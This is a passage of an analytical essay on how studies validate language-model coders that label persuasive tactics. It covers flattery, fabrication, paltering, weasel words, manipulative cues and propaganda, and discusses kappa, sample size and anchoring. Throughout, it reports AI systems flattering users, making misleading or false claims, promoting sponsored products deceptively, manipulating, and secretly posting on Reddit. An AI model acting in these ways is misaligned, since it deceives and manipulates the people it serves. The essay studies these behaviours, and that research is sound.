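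The validation set also came entirely from the third of the study's four experiments, in which the adviser was always GPT-4.5. The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and human advisers. The researchers used the same coder to compare them but acknowledge that they did not assess its reliability for either. On matched questions, flattery fell from 40 percent of conversations with GPT-4.5 to 8 percent with GPT-5. Coding error could produce that drop only if GPT-5.5 missed most of GPT-5's flattery, which is possible if that flattery is subtler, but not very likely. The rise in misleading statements supporting wrong answers, from 66 to 84 percent, is less certain because a modest change in how the coder classifies a newer model's style could account for much of it.

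The comparison with human advisers has better support from the transcripts. Human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of conversations when they argued for the right answer, compared with 4.8 percent for GPT-5. The human examples include the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, which any reasonable coder would mark as false. Still, a typical human message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI, and nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 codes such short messages as accurately as the long explanations in the validation set.

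### Giving the coders the facts

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave their coders a record to check claims against. Participants chose an e-book using a search engine or one of five chat models. In three of the conditions, with 1,207 conversations, the researchers told the chat model to promote books they had randomly chosen as "sponsored". They then had three model coders, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, label each book description for eleven strategies.

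The coders received the user's message and each book's catalogue entry, which gave its original description, average rating, number of reviews and genres. Coders check claims against this short record rather than against the world, and the codebook uses it to separate two kinds of untruth. Calling a book with a 3.6 rating a 4.5-star book is hard fabrication, because the catalogue contradicts it. Saying that critics consider the book essential is embellishment if the catalogue neither supports nor contradicts it.

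A label counted only if all three models applied it. Salvi and colleagues compared these labels with those that two researchers agreed on, for 75 descriptions that they had not used to develop the codebook. The average kappa was 0.88. The last column below gives the number of descriptions that both researchers marked, calculated from the paper's published agreement rates.

| Strategy | Two people | Single models with each other | Three-model vote with people | Marked by both people |
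|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 13 |
| Social proof | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Personalization | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 13 |
| Embellishment | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8 |
| Hard fabrication | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Sponsorship as a sign of quality | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Active hedging | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 22 |
| Understated description | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 23 |
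| Negative contrast | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Negative embellishment | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Negative fabrication | none | none | none | 0 |

These figures are much better than those for the advisers, but half of the ten strategies' kappas are based on four descriptions or fewer. The perfect score for presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality comes from a single description. Negative fabrication, a false claim that puts a book in a bad light, never occurred in the sample, so the comparison could not test it. The paper gives it an alpha of 1.00 because all the coders agreed that it was absent, and includes that value in its average alpha. The researchers do warn that the prevalence of this code should be interpreted with caution.

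The published statistics imply that both human coders marked the same two descriptions as hard fabrication, while the three models, which all had the catalogue, marked eight, three and two. A study using only the model that marked eight would have reported a prevalence of about 11 percent in this sample, four times the human figure. The voting rule, which required the models to be unanimous, removed all of the extra labels.

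Disagreement over tone remained after the vote. For active hedging, which covers caveats and warnings that make a book less appealing, all three models marked 29 descriptions and both people marked 22. One of the two people had also marked the tactic in six of the seven extra descriptions, so the disagreement was mostly about borderline cases, which were counted as absent in the human reference.

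Salvi and colleagues use these labels to compare sponsored books with the rest, but their prompt showed the coders whether each book was sponsored and told them to ignore it. A coder that associated sponsorship with warmer treatment might label identical sentences differently. The reported differences are often too large for this to explain entirely. For example, positive amplification was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books in the main persuasion condition. But the average kappa cannot rule out such a bias, because it combines both types of book.

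### Tactics that a coder can see

If coders disagreed mainly because they lacked facts, they should agree easily on anything visible in the wording. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides a useful test of this. GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations in which AI models argued with people about the minimum wage or college tuition for undocumented immigrants, scoring each of ten strategies from 1 to 5. A research assistant reviewed a random 100 of the conversations. The paper reports agreement as a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

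Agreement was 0.94 for calls to action and 0.90 for citing sources and numbers. Raters can identify both from specific wording, such as an instruction to phone a representative or the name of an institute, without checking whether the cited study exists. Agreement was lower for offering concrete alternatives (0.76), argumentative framing (0.72), tailored messages (0.70), rapport (0.66) and moral appeals (0.58).

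Agreement was only 0.50 for asking questions about the user's situation, although a question is at least as easy to spot as a citation. The scale is probably the problem. The codebook assigns a 3 for one or two general questions and a 5 for several specific ones, and it excludes rhetorical questions, so two people who notice the same questions can still choose different scores. Agreement was 0.49 for collaborative framing, in which the model presents the conversation as joint problem-solving. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 gave lower scores when the chatbot moralised, whereas the human coder did not lower scores for moralising as long as the chatbot was not hostile.

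Hedging and trade-offs had the lowest agreement, at 0.22. The definition covers either an admission of uncertainty or a genuine trade-off. The assistant gave more weight to the first and GPT-5.2 to the second, and Chen and colleagues conclude that both readings were reasonable. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.11. Chen and colleagues report this as significant, but a correlation that small could easily arise by chance in a sample of 100.

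The ambiguity affects the study's result on hedging. Conversations that GPT-5.2 rated one point higher on hedging moved people's opinions 0.12 points less on a five-point scale, and Chen and colleagues suggest that hedging made the argument seem uncertain. But GPT-5.2 was mostly rating discussion of trade-offs, so the result applies more to chatbots that discuss costs and benefits than to chatbots that express doubt. Calls to action had the strongest association with persuasion, and for that tactic the assistant and the model were clearly rating the same thing. Even the better agreement figures may be somewhat high, because the assistant was asked to check whether the model's ratings fitted the conversations, which suggests that the assistant could see the ratings.

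Smaller units seem to make visible tactics easier to code. *Pushback in a Haystack* divides models' reactions to a user's false statement into explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise and confirmation, and labels the exact phrases. Two native speakers of each of five languages coded 200 lines, with the full response as context. Coders did not have to know whether the statement was false, because any phrase that endorses the user's claim counts as confirmation. Kappa is an average over the categories.

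| Language | Two people | Gemini 3.5 Flash with people |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The English figures for praise are well above the 0.53 that Jones and colleagues' raters reached for flattery, although the two categories are closely related. A coder has less to weigh when judging one line than when deciding whether a whole conversation is flattering enough to count. The annotators had also practised together and discussed contested definitions.

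In the other four languages, agreement between people is harder to interpret. The lead annotator proposed labels after reading an English translation, and the other annotators then added, removed or changed labels in the original text. Two people who edit the same draft will tend to agree, even where they would have chosen differently from scratch. This may be why agreement between people is highest in Yoruba, where agreement with the model is lowest. The annotators didn't always accept the draft, though. Both German annotators disagreed that words meaning "vivid" and "practical" were praise, which also suggests that a definition can change slightly between languages.

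In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) coded much longer texts, so their results are less certain. They recorded spoken conversations between GPT-4o and British participants about whether feminism has gone too far. Gemini 2.5 Pro then coded 452 transcripts for sycophancy, six rhetorical techniques, whether each technique strengthened or weakened the user's view, and whether GPT-4o engaged with the user's reasoning. The researchers coded 57 transcripts by hand, using 38 to refine the prompt and keeping 19 for the test. On those 19, Gemini matched the first human coder in 92.1 percent of decisions on average, and a second coder in 90.1 percent.

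Keeping the test transcripts separate was a sound precaution, but there were only 19. If the model and a person agreed on 17 of them for one technique, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 97 percent. Frantzi and colleagues also describe sycophancy as almost universal in their conversations, so high raw agreement on it is easy to reach. They acknowledge that softened criticism may reinforce the view it appears to challenge, and that the line between sycophancy and honest agreement is blurred.

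### Do facts and intent explain the pattern?

Whether a label depends on facts or intentions missing from the text only partly explains how well coders agree on it. Misleading statements and calls to action, at opposite extremes, fit the pattern of agreement falling as that dependence grows. But false statements have the best agreement of any tactic in the adviser study, even though identifying them requires outside facts. People in the shopping experiment agreed least on understated description (flat, perfunctory language), which requires no such facts. Hedging and questions to the user do not fit the pattern either.

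The shopping experiment allows a closer test because it includes both kinds of label and supplied the same information for each. Three of its strategies with positive cases require comparing a claim with the catalogue: embellishment, hard fabrication and negative embellishment. The two people agreed about equally well on these (average kappa 0.85) and on the six strategies that concern tone, comparison or personal fit (0.86). Single models agreed with each other less on the first group (0.58) than on the second (0.78). The factual labels were also rarer, which tends to lower kappa, but social proof and negative contrast were about as rare and the models reached about 0.80 on both. The evidence is weak because there were so few positive cases, but it suggests that a model can have the relevant document and still apply it inconsistently.

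Comparing the shopping experiment with the adviser study cannot show whether supplying the facts improved agreement, because the studies differed in other ways. The shopping codebook was clearer. It explains when to apply each code and when not to, often with a near miss as an example, whereas Jones and colleagues' prompt describes most strategies in a single line. Salvi and colleagues' two coders had also developed the definitions together over several rounds, so they probably shared an understanding that the written rules only partly capture. Their texts were easier to code, since each was a description of one book rather than a conversation of about six messages. Jones and colleagues' category of misleading statements also combines five strategies, which gives raters more opportunities to disagree.

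Better models are a less convincing explanation for the gap between the studies. GPT-5.5, which coded the advisers, is newer than the GPT-5.4 that helped to code the book descriptions. More importantly, a difference between models cannot explain why the human coders also agreed less with each other in the adviser study, where their median kappa was about 0.6, than in the shopping experiment, where their average was 0.87.

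None of these five studies compared coding with and without the catalogue. Researchers could easily do this by coding the same book descriptions both ways, using the same codebook and models. If access to the facts explains the differences in agreement, removing the catalogue should lower agreement on fabrication and embellishment but leave agreement on amplification and hedging unchanged.

The agreement figures provide even less evidence about whether intent makes coding harder. The researchers often knew what they had told the writer models to do, but none of the labels requires a coder to establish whether an omission was deliberate. The idea is still plausible on conceptual grounds.

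The results fit better with a simpler explanation, that coders agree when a codebook directs them to a definite thing in the text or a definite check, and disagree when they have to judge how much is enough or how a passage would affect a reader. For example, Jones and colleagues' raters reached 0.84 and 0.86 on whether the user opened with a statement or a question, which involves looking at one message for one feature. A check can become indefinite because facts are missing or because its threshold is vague.

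### When people disagree too

According to Jones and colleagues, GPT-5.5 agrees with their raters about as much as the raters agree with each other. This is reassuring for false statements, but for misleading statements it means the model does about as well as people who often disagree, which can be interpreted in two very different ways.

Suppose a tactic appears in half of the texts, and each coder makes errors independently and equally often on texts with and without it. The kappa between two coders is then the product of their values of Youden's J:

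$$\kappa_{12} = J_1 J_2$$

Two equally accurate human coders with a kappa of 0.36 would each have a J of 0.6, meaning that each labels 80 percent of texts correctly. If GPT-5.5's kappa with each of them is about 0.48, its J is 0.8, and it labels 90 percent correctly. Under these assumptions, GPT-5.5 is the most accurate of the three coders, and the low kappas reflect human carelessness or fatigue.

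The same kappas could arise if all three coders shared a mistake, such as calling any weak argument for the wrong answer misleading. Their true J values would then be lower than the formula implies. Agreement statistics cannot separate the two possibilities, so someone would have to read the disputed conversations and decide, for each of the five merged strategies, whether the rule applies. If careful readers still disagreed, the category would have no single correct prevalence to estimate.

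Disagreement between coders changes how common understated description appears to be. The agreement statistics imply that one person marked 24 of the 75 descriptions (32 percent), the other marked 34 (45 percent), and the three-model vote marked 22 (29 percent). Salvi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 between the vote and the human consensus, compared with 0.67 between the two people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the consensus excludes every description on which the people differed. The vote's kappa with each person separately averages 0.62, slightly below the 0.67 between the two people.

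Matching human agreement is a reasonable standard if the aim is to replace a second human coder, since the model's figure is then about as defensible as another person's. It is not enough to support a claim that 29 percent of descriptions undersell a book. Claims about large differences are safer. In the main persuasion condition, understated descriptions were 42 percentage points more common for books without sponsorship, and a coder with a stricter or looser idea of "perfunctory" would probably still find a wide gap if they applied the same standard to both groups.

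## How the design of a validation study changes its result

When researchers check a model coder against people, the same coder can look poor or perfect depending on who labels the test texts, what those people see beforehand and which texts count towards the score. Liang and colleagues checked OpenAI's o3-mini in several ways and published each result. The model labelled AI assistants' answers for paltering, weasel words, unverified claims and empty rhetoric, which is fluent language with no substance.

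### One coder, several scores

In the main study, 1,200 people in the United States judged answers to 30 scenarios without seeing o3-mini's labels. Each person read one exchange and decided whether the answer used one tactic, and ten people judged each combination of answer and tactic. The researchers compared o3-mini's labels with the majority view, first for all 30 answers and then only for those on which at least 80 percent of people agreed. In a second study, 300 people read o3-mini's labels and reasoning before saying whether they agreed.

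| Tactic | Alpha among people | Coder matches majority | Kappa with majority | Match where 80% of people agree | People who agree after reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 21 of 30 | 0.41 | 100% | 96% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 21 of 30 | 0.39 | 100% | 92% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 25 of 30 | 0.21 | 100% | 90% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 27 of 30 | 0.80 | 100% | 89% |

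For paltering, a reader could come away with a figure of 70, 92 or 100 percent, depending on the column.

The alphas are very low. If "present" and "absent" were about equally common, an alpha of 0.18 means that two people disagreed about the same answer 41 percent of the time, when coin flips would give 50. A majority of ten can still be a usable reference, because individual quirks partly average out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliability grows with more raters, gives the expected correlation between the average judgments of two separate panels of $k$ people:

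$$R_k = \frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

With ten people in each panel, the correlation between panels is 0.69 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.55 for paltering and 0.24 for weasel words. A second panel would often have judged weasel words differently, and no coder could have matched both panels closely.

Liang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subjective nature of the judgments, but the design probably added to it. Each rater judged only one answer, so they had no practice, and none of them saw the information that some assistants were withholding. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) studied an easier task, comparing a model's answer with a correct one, and prepared its raters far more thoroughly. The researchers chose professionals with relevant expertise, ran a 350-task pilot and required 80 percent accuracy before the main rating began. The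 raters reached an average kappa of 0.80 with one another, and half of the 54 models tested performed at about that level or better. Having the correct answer available probably explains most of the difference from Liang and colleagues' study, but selecting and training raters also raises agreement.

Liang and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0.21 for weasel words mainly to one label being much more common than the other. Their figures, a kappa of 0.211 with 25 matches out of 30, are possible only if the coder and the majority agreed on 24 answers with the common label and one with the rare label. Anyone who gave all 30 answers the common label would have matched the majority at least 25 times. Their explanation is therefore arithmetically sound, but the 83 percent accuracy is not evidence that o3-mini can tell evasive answers from others.

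The same reconstruction for unverified claims shows that all three mismatches were in the same direction, so the coder's prevalence figure differed from the majority's by ten percentage points even on the tactic it coded best.

### Leaving out disputed answers

Liang and colleagues do not report how many answers passed the 80 percent filter. For empty rhetoric and paltering, the filter must have removed at least nine of the 30 answers, because the coder mismatched nine before filtering and none afterward. For weasel words, the filter left at most one answer with the rare label. The perfect kappa for weasel words therefore depends either on that one answer or on a convention of setting kappa to 1 when everyone gives the same label and kappa is undefined.

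It still makes sense to test a coder on clear answers. If people split six to four, a researcher learns little by marking the coder wrong for siding with the four. Some of the split may come from people who skimmed the text, and a perfect coder would lose points for their mistakes. A coder that fails on clear cases is also unusable, so it is worth checking for such failures, and o3-mini passed that check.

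A researcher who publishes a prevalence figure applies the coder to every answer, including the disputed ones. Suppose people agree on 60 percent of answers, and the coder labels 98 percent of those correctly. In the disputed 40 percent, the coder finds paltering in 70 percent of answers, while the majority of people finds it in 50 percent. The coder scores 98 percent in a validation study that uses only the agreed answers, but its labels on the disputed answers alone raise the prevalence figure by eight percentage points compared with the majority's labels.

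Agreement among people can also hide ambiguity. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate what raters consider reasonable from the single option that a form makes them choose. They write the distribution of recorded labels for text $i$ as

$$O_i = \mathbf{F}_i(\mathbf{E}_i\,\theta_i^{*})$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ gives the shares of people who, after careful thought, would accept only "yes", only "no" or both. $\mathbf{E}_i$ describes their slips of attention, and $\mathbf{F}_i$ describes how they choose when more than one option seems reasonable. Suppose every rater thinks "yes" and "no" are both reasonable labels for whether "Great question!" is flattery, but 85 percent choose "no" when they have to pick. The answer would probably pass a filter that requires 80 percent agreement, and a coder that chose "yes" would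 be marked wrong even though every rater considers that label reasonable.

The design of a validation study can affect which coder a researcher picks. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate text for toxicity. The model chosen using the usual comparison with single labels performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen using their own method. They suggest letting raters mark every option they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option.

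A researcher who cares only about blatant cases can instead count an answer as paltering only if at least 80 percent of people said it was, and count all the others as negatives. Guerdan and colleagues treat such a cutoff as a policy decision. Unlike a consensus filter, it keeps the borderline answers in the test, and the coder has to reject them.

### Showing people the label first

In Liang and colleagues' second study, a majority of the ten raters agreed with every label that o3-mini had given. The researchers ran this study because they suspected that untrained people overlook subtle tactics such as weasel words. They acknowledge that the model's reasoning probably anchored the participants, pulling their judgments towards the answer they saw first. They say the design can show whether people accept labels that come with an explanation, but not whether people would have reached the same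 labels unprompted.

The ranking of the tactics also changed. Unverified claims had the highest accuracy in the blind study but the lowest acceptance in the second, while empty rhetoric went from joint last to first. The tactics differ by only a few points in the second study, so the change may be due to chance. But if acceptance were just an inflated measure of accuracy, the ranking should have stayed roughly the same. Acceptance may partly reflect how convincing an explanation o3-mini can write for each tactic.

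Some of the extra agreement could be genuine, because a good explanation can point out something a reader missed. But people also move towards a model's labels when they see no explanation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled quotes from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, without reasons, and others saw no suggestions.

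The suggestions changed the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate the models, the models' measured performance also rose significantly. The assisted workers were no faster, but most groups felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the unassisted workers, so the shift does not seem to come from people who had stopped reading. Labelling themes differs from labelling misleading tactics, but both tasks allow more than one plausible answer, and suggestions have the most influence in such cases.

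Annotators in a validation study described as blind may still see the label they are checking. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which some AI agents tried to persuade others. GPT-5-mini coded the persuaders' messages for six principles of influence, including social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. To test the coding, two annotators read 50 messages. Beside each principle they saw the coder's verdict, "present" or "absent", and marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers call this evaluation blind because the interface hid which model had written the message and which had coded it. The annotators judged 87.3 percent of the verdicts correct, ranging from 81 percent for liking to 91 percent for social proof.

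Suppose the annotators, left to themselves, would have chosen the coder's label in a share $a$ of cases, and that in a share $s$ of the remaining cases they accept it because it is in front of them. The share they mark as correct is then

$$a + s(1-a)$$

A figure of 87.3 percent could mean that seeing the verdicts did not sway the annotators at all. It could also mean that they would have agreed with 75 percent of the verdicts without seeing them and were swayed on about half of the rest. We cannot tell which from this design. Hiding the verdicts would have added almost no work, since each annotator would still have made 300 decisions, and the researchers could then have calculated kappa.

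The researchers also address the worry that the coder might score well because most principles are absent from most messages. The annotators accepted 86.2 percent of the "present" verdicts and 88.2 percent of the "absent" ones, but these rates pool all six principles. In the main analysis, the coder found commitment in about 75 percent of messages and reciprocity in about 17 percent, so the "present" verdicts come mostly from the common principles. If the reciprocity figure is roughly right, a coder that never applied that label would be correct about 83 percent of the time, which is the score GPT-5-mini received for it.

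### Clear examples and edge cases

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports an accuracy of 0.948 for its model coder on one set of texts and 0.573 on another. The coder looks for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency.

The researchers built the first set from clear examples of each cue's presence and absence. Two to five outside experts, all university professors who study manipulation, deception or influence, labelled each example. The second set, which the researchers call a challenge set, contains up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the coder had flagged, so it has many edge cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each of these responses using written definitions and examples, and the researchers later contrast such lay judgments with expert ones.

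The difficulty of the texts and the expertise of the labellers changed together, so either or both could have caused the gap between the two scores. The researchers attribute it to the difficulty of automating nuanced judgments, especially in edge cases. They also had experts relabel a small number of responses from the challenge set. The experts agreed more with the coder (alpha = 0.15) than with the laypeople (alpha = −0.046). The researchers take this as a sign that the coder has learned a more stable, if conservative, version of the cues.

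That comparison gives reason to distrust the lay labels, but it only weakly supports the coder, because an alpha of 0.15 is not far above chance. The challenge set also contains only responses that the earlier coder had flagged, so it cannot be used to find manipulation that the earlier coder missed.

If the published figures pool all eight cues, the accuracy of 0.573 and precision of 0.699 on the challenge set mean that Youden's J was at most about 0.19. On the clear examples, it was about 0.89. A researcher comparing two chatbots would conclude from the first value that the coder's errors had reduced the measured difference between them by at least four fifths, and from the second that they had reduced it by about a tenth.

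Neither set resembles ordinary conversation, in which most responses don't contain a cue or come close to containing one. Results from real conversations suggest that the coder makes fewer false positives there than on either set. On the clear examples, its false positive rate is about 4.6 percent per cue. If errors on the eight cues were independent, that rate would put at least one false label on 31 percent of harmless responses. But when the chatbot had a persuasive goal and no instruction to use manipulative cues, the coder found a cue in only 8.8 percent of the chatbot's responses. The false positive rate in real conversations must therefore have been lower, unless the false labels fell mostly on the same responses.

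### How much thirty answers can show

Liang and colleagues' main study had 1,200 participants, but it tested the coder on only 30 answers per tactic. Adding raters makes the reference labels more stable, but it doesn't show how the coder would perform on other answers.

The standard exact method turns a score into a range of plausible accuracies. For 27 correct labels out of 30, it finds the lowest accuracy $p_L$ at which a score of 27 or more would still happen 2.5 percent of the time, and the highest accuracy $p_U$ at which a score of 27 or less would:

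$$\sum_{k=27}^{30}\binom{30}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{30-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{27}\binom{30}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{30-k}=0.025$$

The 95 percent interval is roughly 73 to 98 percent, so the coder's true rate of agreement could mean that it nearly always agrees with majorities of this kind, or that it disagrees with them about one time in four. For the 21 matches on paltering, the interval is 51 to 85 percent, which overlaps with the interval for unverified claims, so even the largest gap in the table is uncertain.

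A perfect score on few answers is also uncertain. If $n$ answers pass a consensus filter and the coder codes them all correctly, the lower limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy is $0.025^{1/n}$. This limit is 84 percent for 21 answers, the most that could have passed the filter for paltering, and 69 percent for ten.

A random sample of about 140 answers can estimate an accuracy near 90 percent to within about five points in either direction. Estimating sensitivity as precisely takes a larger sample, because only the answers that contain the tactic count toward it. If the tactic appears in one answer in ten, a random sample of 30 contains about three examples, and a coder that finds all three could still have a true sensitivity as low as 29 percent.

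These intervals assume that the researchers did not use the test answers to improve the coder. Fang and colleagues warn that luck can inflate the score when researchers pick the best-scoring prompt, and with only 30 answers this effect can be large. If ten prompts are each correct 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, the best of them will on average score 27 out of 30. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the boost is smaller. Rewriting a codebook after reading the coder's mistakes has a similar effect, because the new rules fit the particular answers that led to them. The revision may well improve the coder, but researchers need fresh answers to measure by how much.

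### Applying the coder to different texts

Liang and colleagues took all 30 answers in their human study from one collection of assistant scenarios, but they also used o3-mini to code shopping conversations and political answers. They report their largest effect in the shopping conversations, where training on human feedback increased paltering by 57.8 percent. If o3-mini's error rates were the same before and after training, its errors would have shrunk the measured increase, but the trained model's more enthusiastic style could have affected the coding and inflated it. The human study can't show which happened because it included no shopping conversations.

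Weasel words were the most common tactic in the political answers. In one set of conspiracy prompts, o3-mini found them in 91 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers. That is very high for the tactic people agreed on least, and no one checked the coding of this type of text against human judgments.

Jones and colleagues took the same risk with GPT-5 and human advisers, but Google DeepMind's researchers were more cautious. They ran experiments on public policy, finance and health, but coded manipulative cues only for public policy, because their validation texts were about that subject.

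The source of a text can matter even within one subject. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate, the coder found cues in 30.3 percent of the chatbot's responses to real participants and 64.5 percent of its responses to simulated ones. The researchers attributed this gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Their validation texts came from both kinds of conversation, so reporting the coder's accuracy separately for each would have shown whether coding errors also contributed.

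The study of persuasive agents reported its result separately for each company's models. Its 50 test messages came from all four models that had played the persuader, with 25 from OpenAI's models and 25 from Google's. The annotators accepted 86.3 percent of the coder's verdicts on the OpenAI messages and 88.3 percent on the Google messages. Because the samples were small and the annotators could see the coder's verdicts, this check could have revealed only a large difference in error rates.

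## Experiments on surface wording

A coder that only looks for the word "might" can still agree well with people about evasion if nearly all the evasive answers in the validation sample contain the word and the others rarely do. In this case "might" is a surface marker, a word, tone or format that often goes with a tactic but does not make a text an instance of it. When the marker and the tactic nearly always occur together, researchers cannot tell from agreement figures which one the coder is responding to. They can find out by reading the coder's mistakes, or by changing a text's wording while keeping its content the same.

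### Over-labelled propaganda

*Council of LLMs* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 200 sentences from news articles and 200 from posts on X by journalists at politically biased outlets. Human coders had marked half of each set as propaganda. The prompt defined 17 propaganda techniques for the models to look for, and a sentence counted as propaganda if the model named at least one. The last column for each source below is calculated from the published rates. A model that matched the human coders' total would label 50 percent of the sentences as propaganda.

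| Model | News: sensitivity | News: specificity | News: share labelled | X: sensitivity | X: specificity | X: share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 67% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.55 | 70% | 0.73 | 0.80 | 47% |
| o3 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 76% | 0.86 | 0.56 | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 65% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.97 | 0.44 | 77% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 75% |
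| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 0.95 | 0.56 | 70% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 63% |

All six models overcounted propaganda in the news sentences. GPT-4o flagged 45 percent of the sentences that people had judged free of propaganda. In a more realistic set, where 10 percent of sentences were propaganda, the same error rates would lead it to flag about 50 percent of all sentences.

The counting rule partly explains the false positives, because a sentence is flagged if a model finds any of 17 techniques. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of only 3.5 percent per technique would flag 45 percent of clean sentences. But the models wrongly reported some techniques more than others, most often loaded language. For the GPT models, name calling and doubt came next. On X, the GPT models also often applied the slogans label, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to capital letters and punchy phrasing.

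They conclude that the models are especially sensitive to these techniques. The counts alone don't establish this, because a label that a model uses often will produce many false positives even if it is as reliable as the others, and they don't count the correct uses of each label. Individual mistakes are better evidence. One model found loaded language in "Completing this poll grants you access to Freedom Outpost updates free of charge", citing the strong positive connotations of "freedom". The codebook requires emotional language used to influence an audience, and here the word is just part of a name.

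Another sentence begins "As a firearms expert, he questioned the lack of flashes", and a model labelled it as both appeal to authority and doubt. The first label is wrong by the study's definition, since nobody in the sentence treats a claim as true because an expert supports it. The second is harder to fault, because the codebook defines doubt as questioning the credibility of someone or something, which is what the man does. Here the codebook's definition matches the surface reading, so a model that followed it perfectly would still over-label. Sharma and colleagues class this example as overreaching and some other disagreements as defensible, but they don't say how many false positives fall into each group.

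The researchers showed each model the first-round labels and reasons, with the models' names removed, and asked it to label every sentence again. GPT-4o's false positive rate rose from 45 to 57 percent on news and from 20 to 45 percent on X. Apparently, a fluent reason for a wrong label can lead another model to make the same error.

### Hedged claims and other people's biases

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to code the 1,532 comments those accounts posted. The codes included eight cognitive biases that an argument can exploit, such as the law of small numbers (generalising from a few cases) and the illusion of validity (unwarranted certainty).

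Two annotators checked a first pass of 400 labels, 50 for each bias, and found three recurring errors. First, the model flagged comments that described a bias in someone else's reasoning. For example, it might flag "You're judging all landlords by the one who cheated you", which uses the vocabulary of the law of small numbers but argues against it. Second, the model flagged hedged claims as illusions of validity, although a writer who says "probably" is not claiming certainty. Third, it marked the wrong words as evidence.

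Jaidka and Ahmed then rewrote the codebook. Many of the new rules specify a marker and what else the comment must contain. An anecdote counts as the law of small numbers only if a general claim follows it. The affect heuristic means letting feeling replace analysis, so emotional language that accompanies a sound argument does not count. One-sided advocacy counts as confirmation bias only if the writer suppresses or dismisses contrary evidence.

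After the revision, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.835 with each other, and the model had 0.895 with one and 0.920 with the other. The paper's list of errors is more useful to other researchers than these kappas, which are flattering for two reasons. The researchers tested the new codebook on the same 400 items that had prompted it, so they call the accuracy an upper bound. They also built the reference by flipping the model's label wherever an annotator marked it wrong, so the annotators could see the labels they were judging. The paper gives no agreement figure for the first pass, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

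One of the new rules may also have replaced an error caused by surface wording with the opposite error. Under the prompt, the coder should not apply the illusion of validity to comments containing phrases such as "I think" or "probably". Half of the comments are longer than 226 words, so "I think you mean well" could exempt a comment that also makes a prediction with total certainty. A later instruction in the prompt excludes only hedged assertions, which is the better rule. If the model followed the broader rule, the published figure of 27 percent for this bias is too low.

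People also respond to surface markers. The model's lowest agreement with any annotator was a kappa of 0.715, on the affect heuristic. Jaidka and Ahmed explain that the model applied the strict rule, while people were more inclined to label emotional comments as biased.

### "Might" and "could" in a definition

The prompt that Liang and colleagues gave o3-mini describes weasel words as vague or evasive language and lists markers to look for, including "might", "could", passive constructions and unnamed experts. It does not exclude honest uncertainty, although a well-calibrated hedge can use "might" or "could" without being evasive.

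One of the study's shopping scenarios provides a test case. A customer insists on a television with HDR, a display feature, and the assistant's private product list does not specify HDR for any of the three sets on offer. Two invented replies about one of them, option B, separate the hedge from the evasion:

> Option B might have HDR, but its listing doesn't say either way.

> Option B might have HDR, and its 4K picture is superb.

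Both replies contain "might", and both are true. The customer learns from the first exactly how much the assistant knows. The second keeps a sale possible and hides that the assistant has no information about HDR. A coder that applies the definition should label only the second, but one that matches words from the list will label both.

Liang and colleagues did not test whether o3-mini can separate such pairs. Their comparison with human coders cannot settle the question, because people agreed less on weasel words than on any other tactic. If o3-mini cannot separate the pairs, the error would probably distort their before-and-after comparison. When the product list left a feature unspecified, Llama-3-8B treated the feature as unknown in 62.3 percent of its answers before training on human feedback, but in only 9.7 percent afterwards. A coder that mistook honest uncertainty for evasion would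 therefore overcount weasel words more before the training than after it, and any increase caused by the training would look too small.

### Rewriting papers to sound more or less certain

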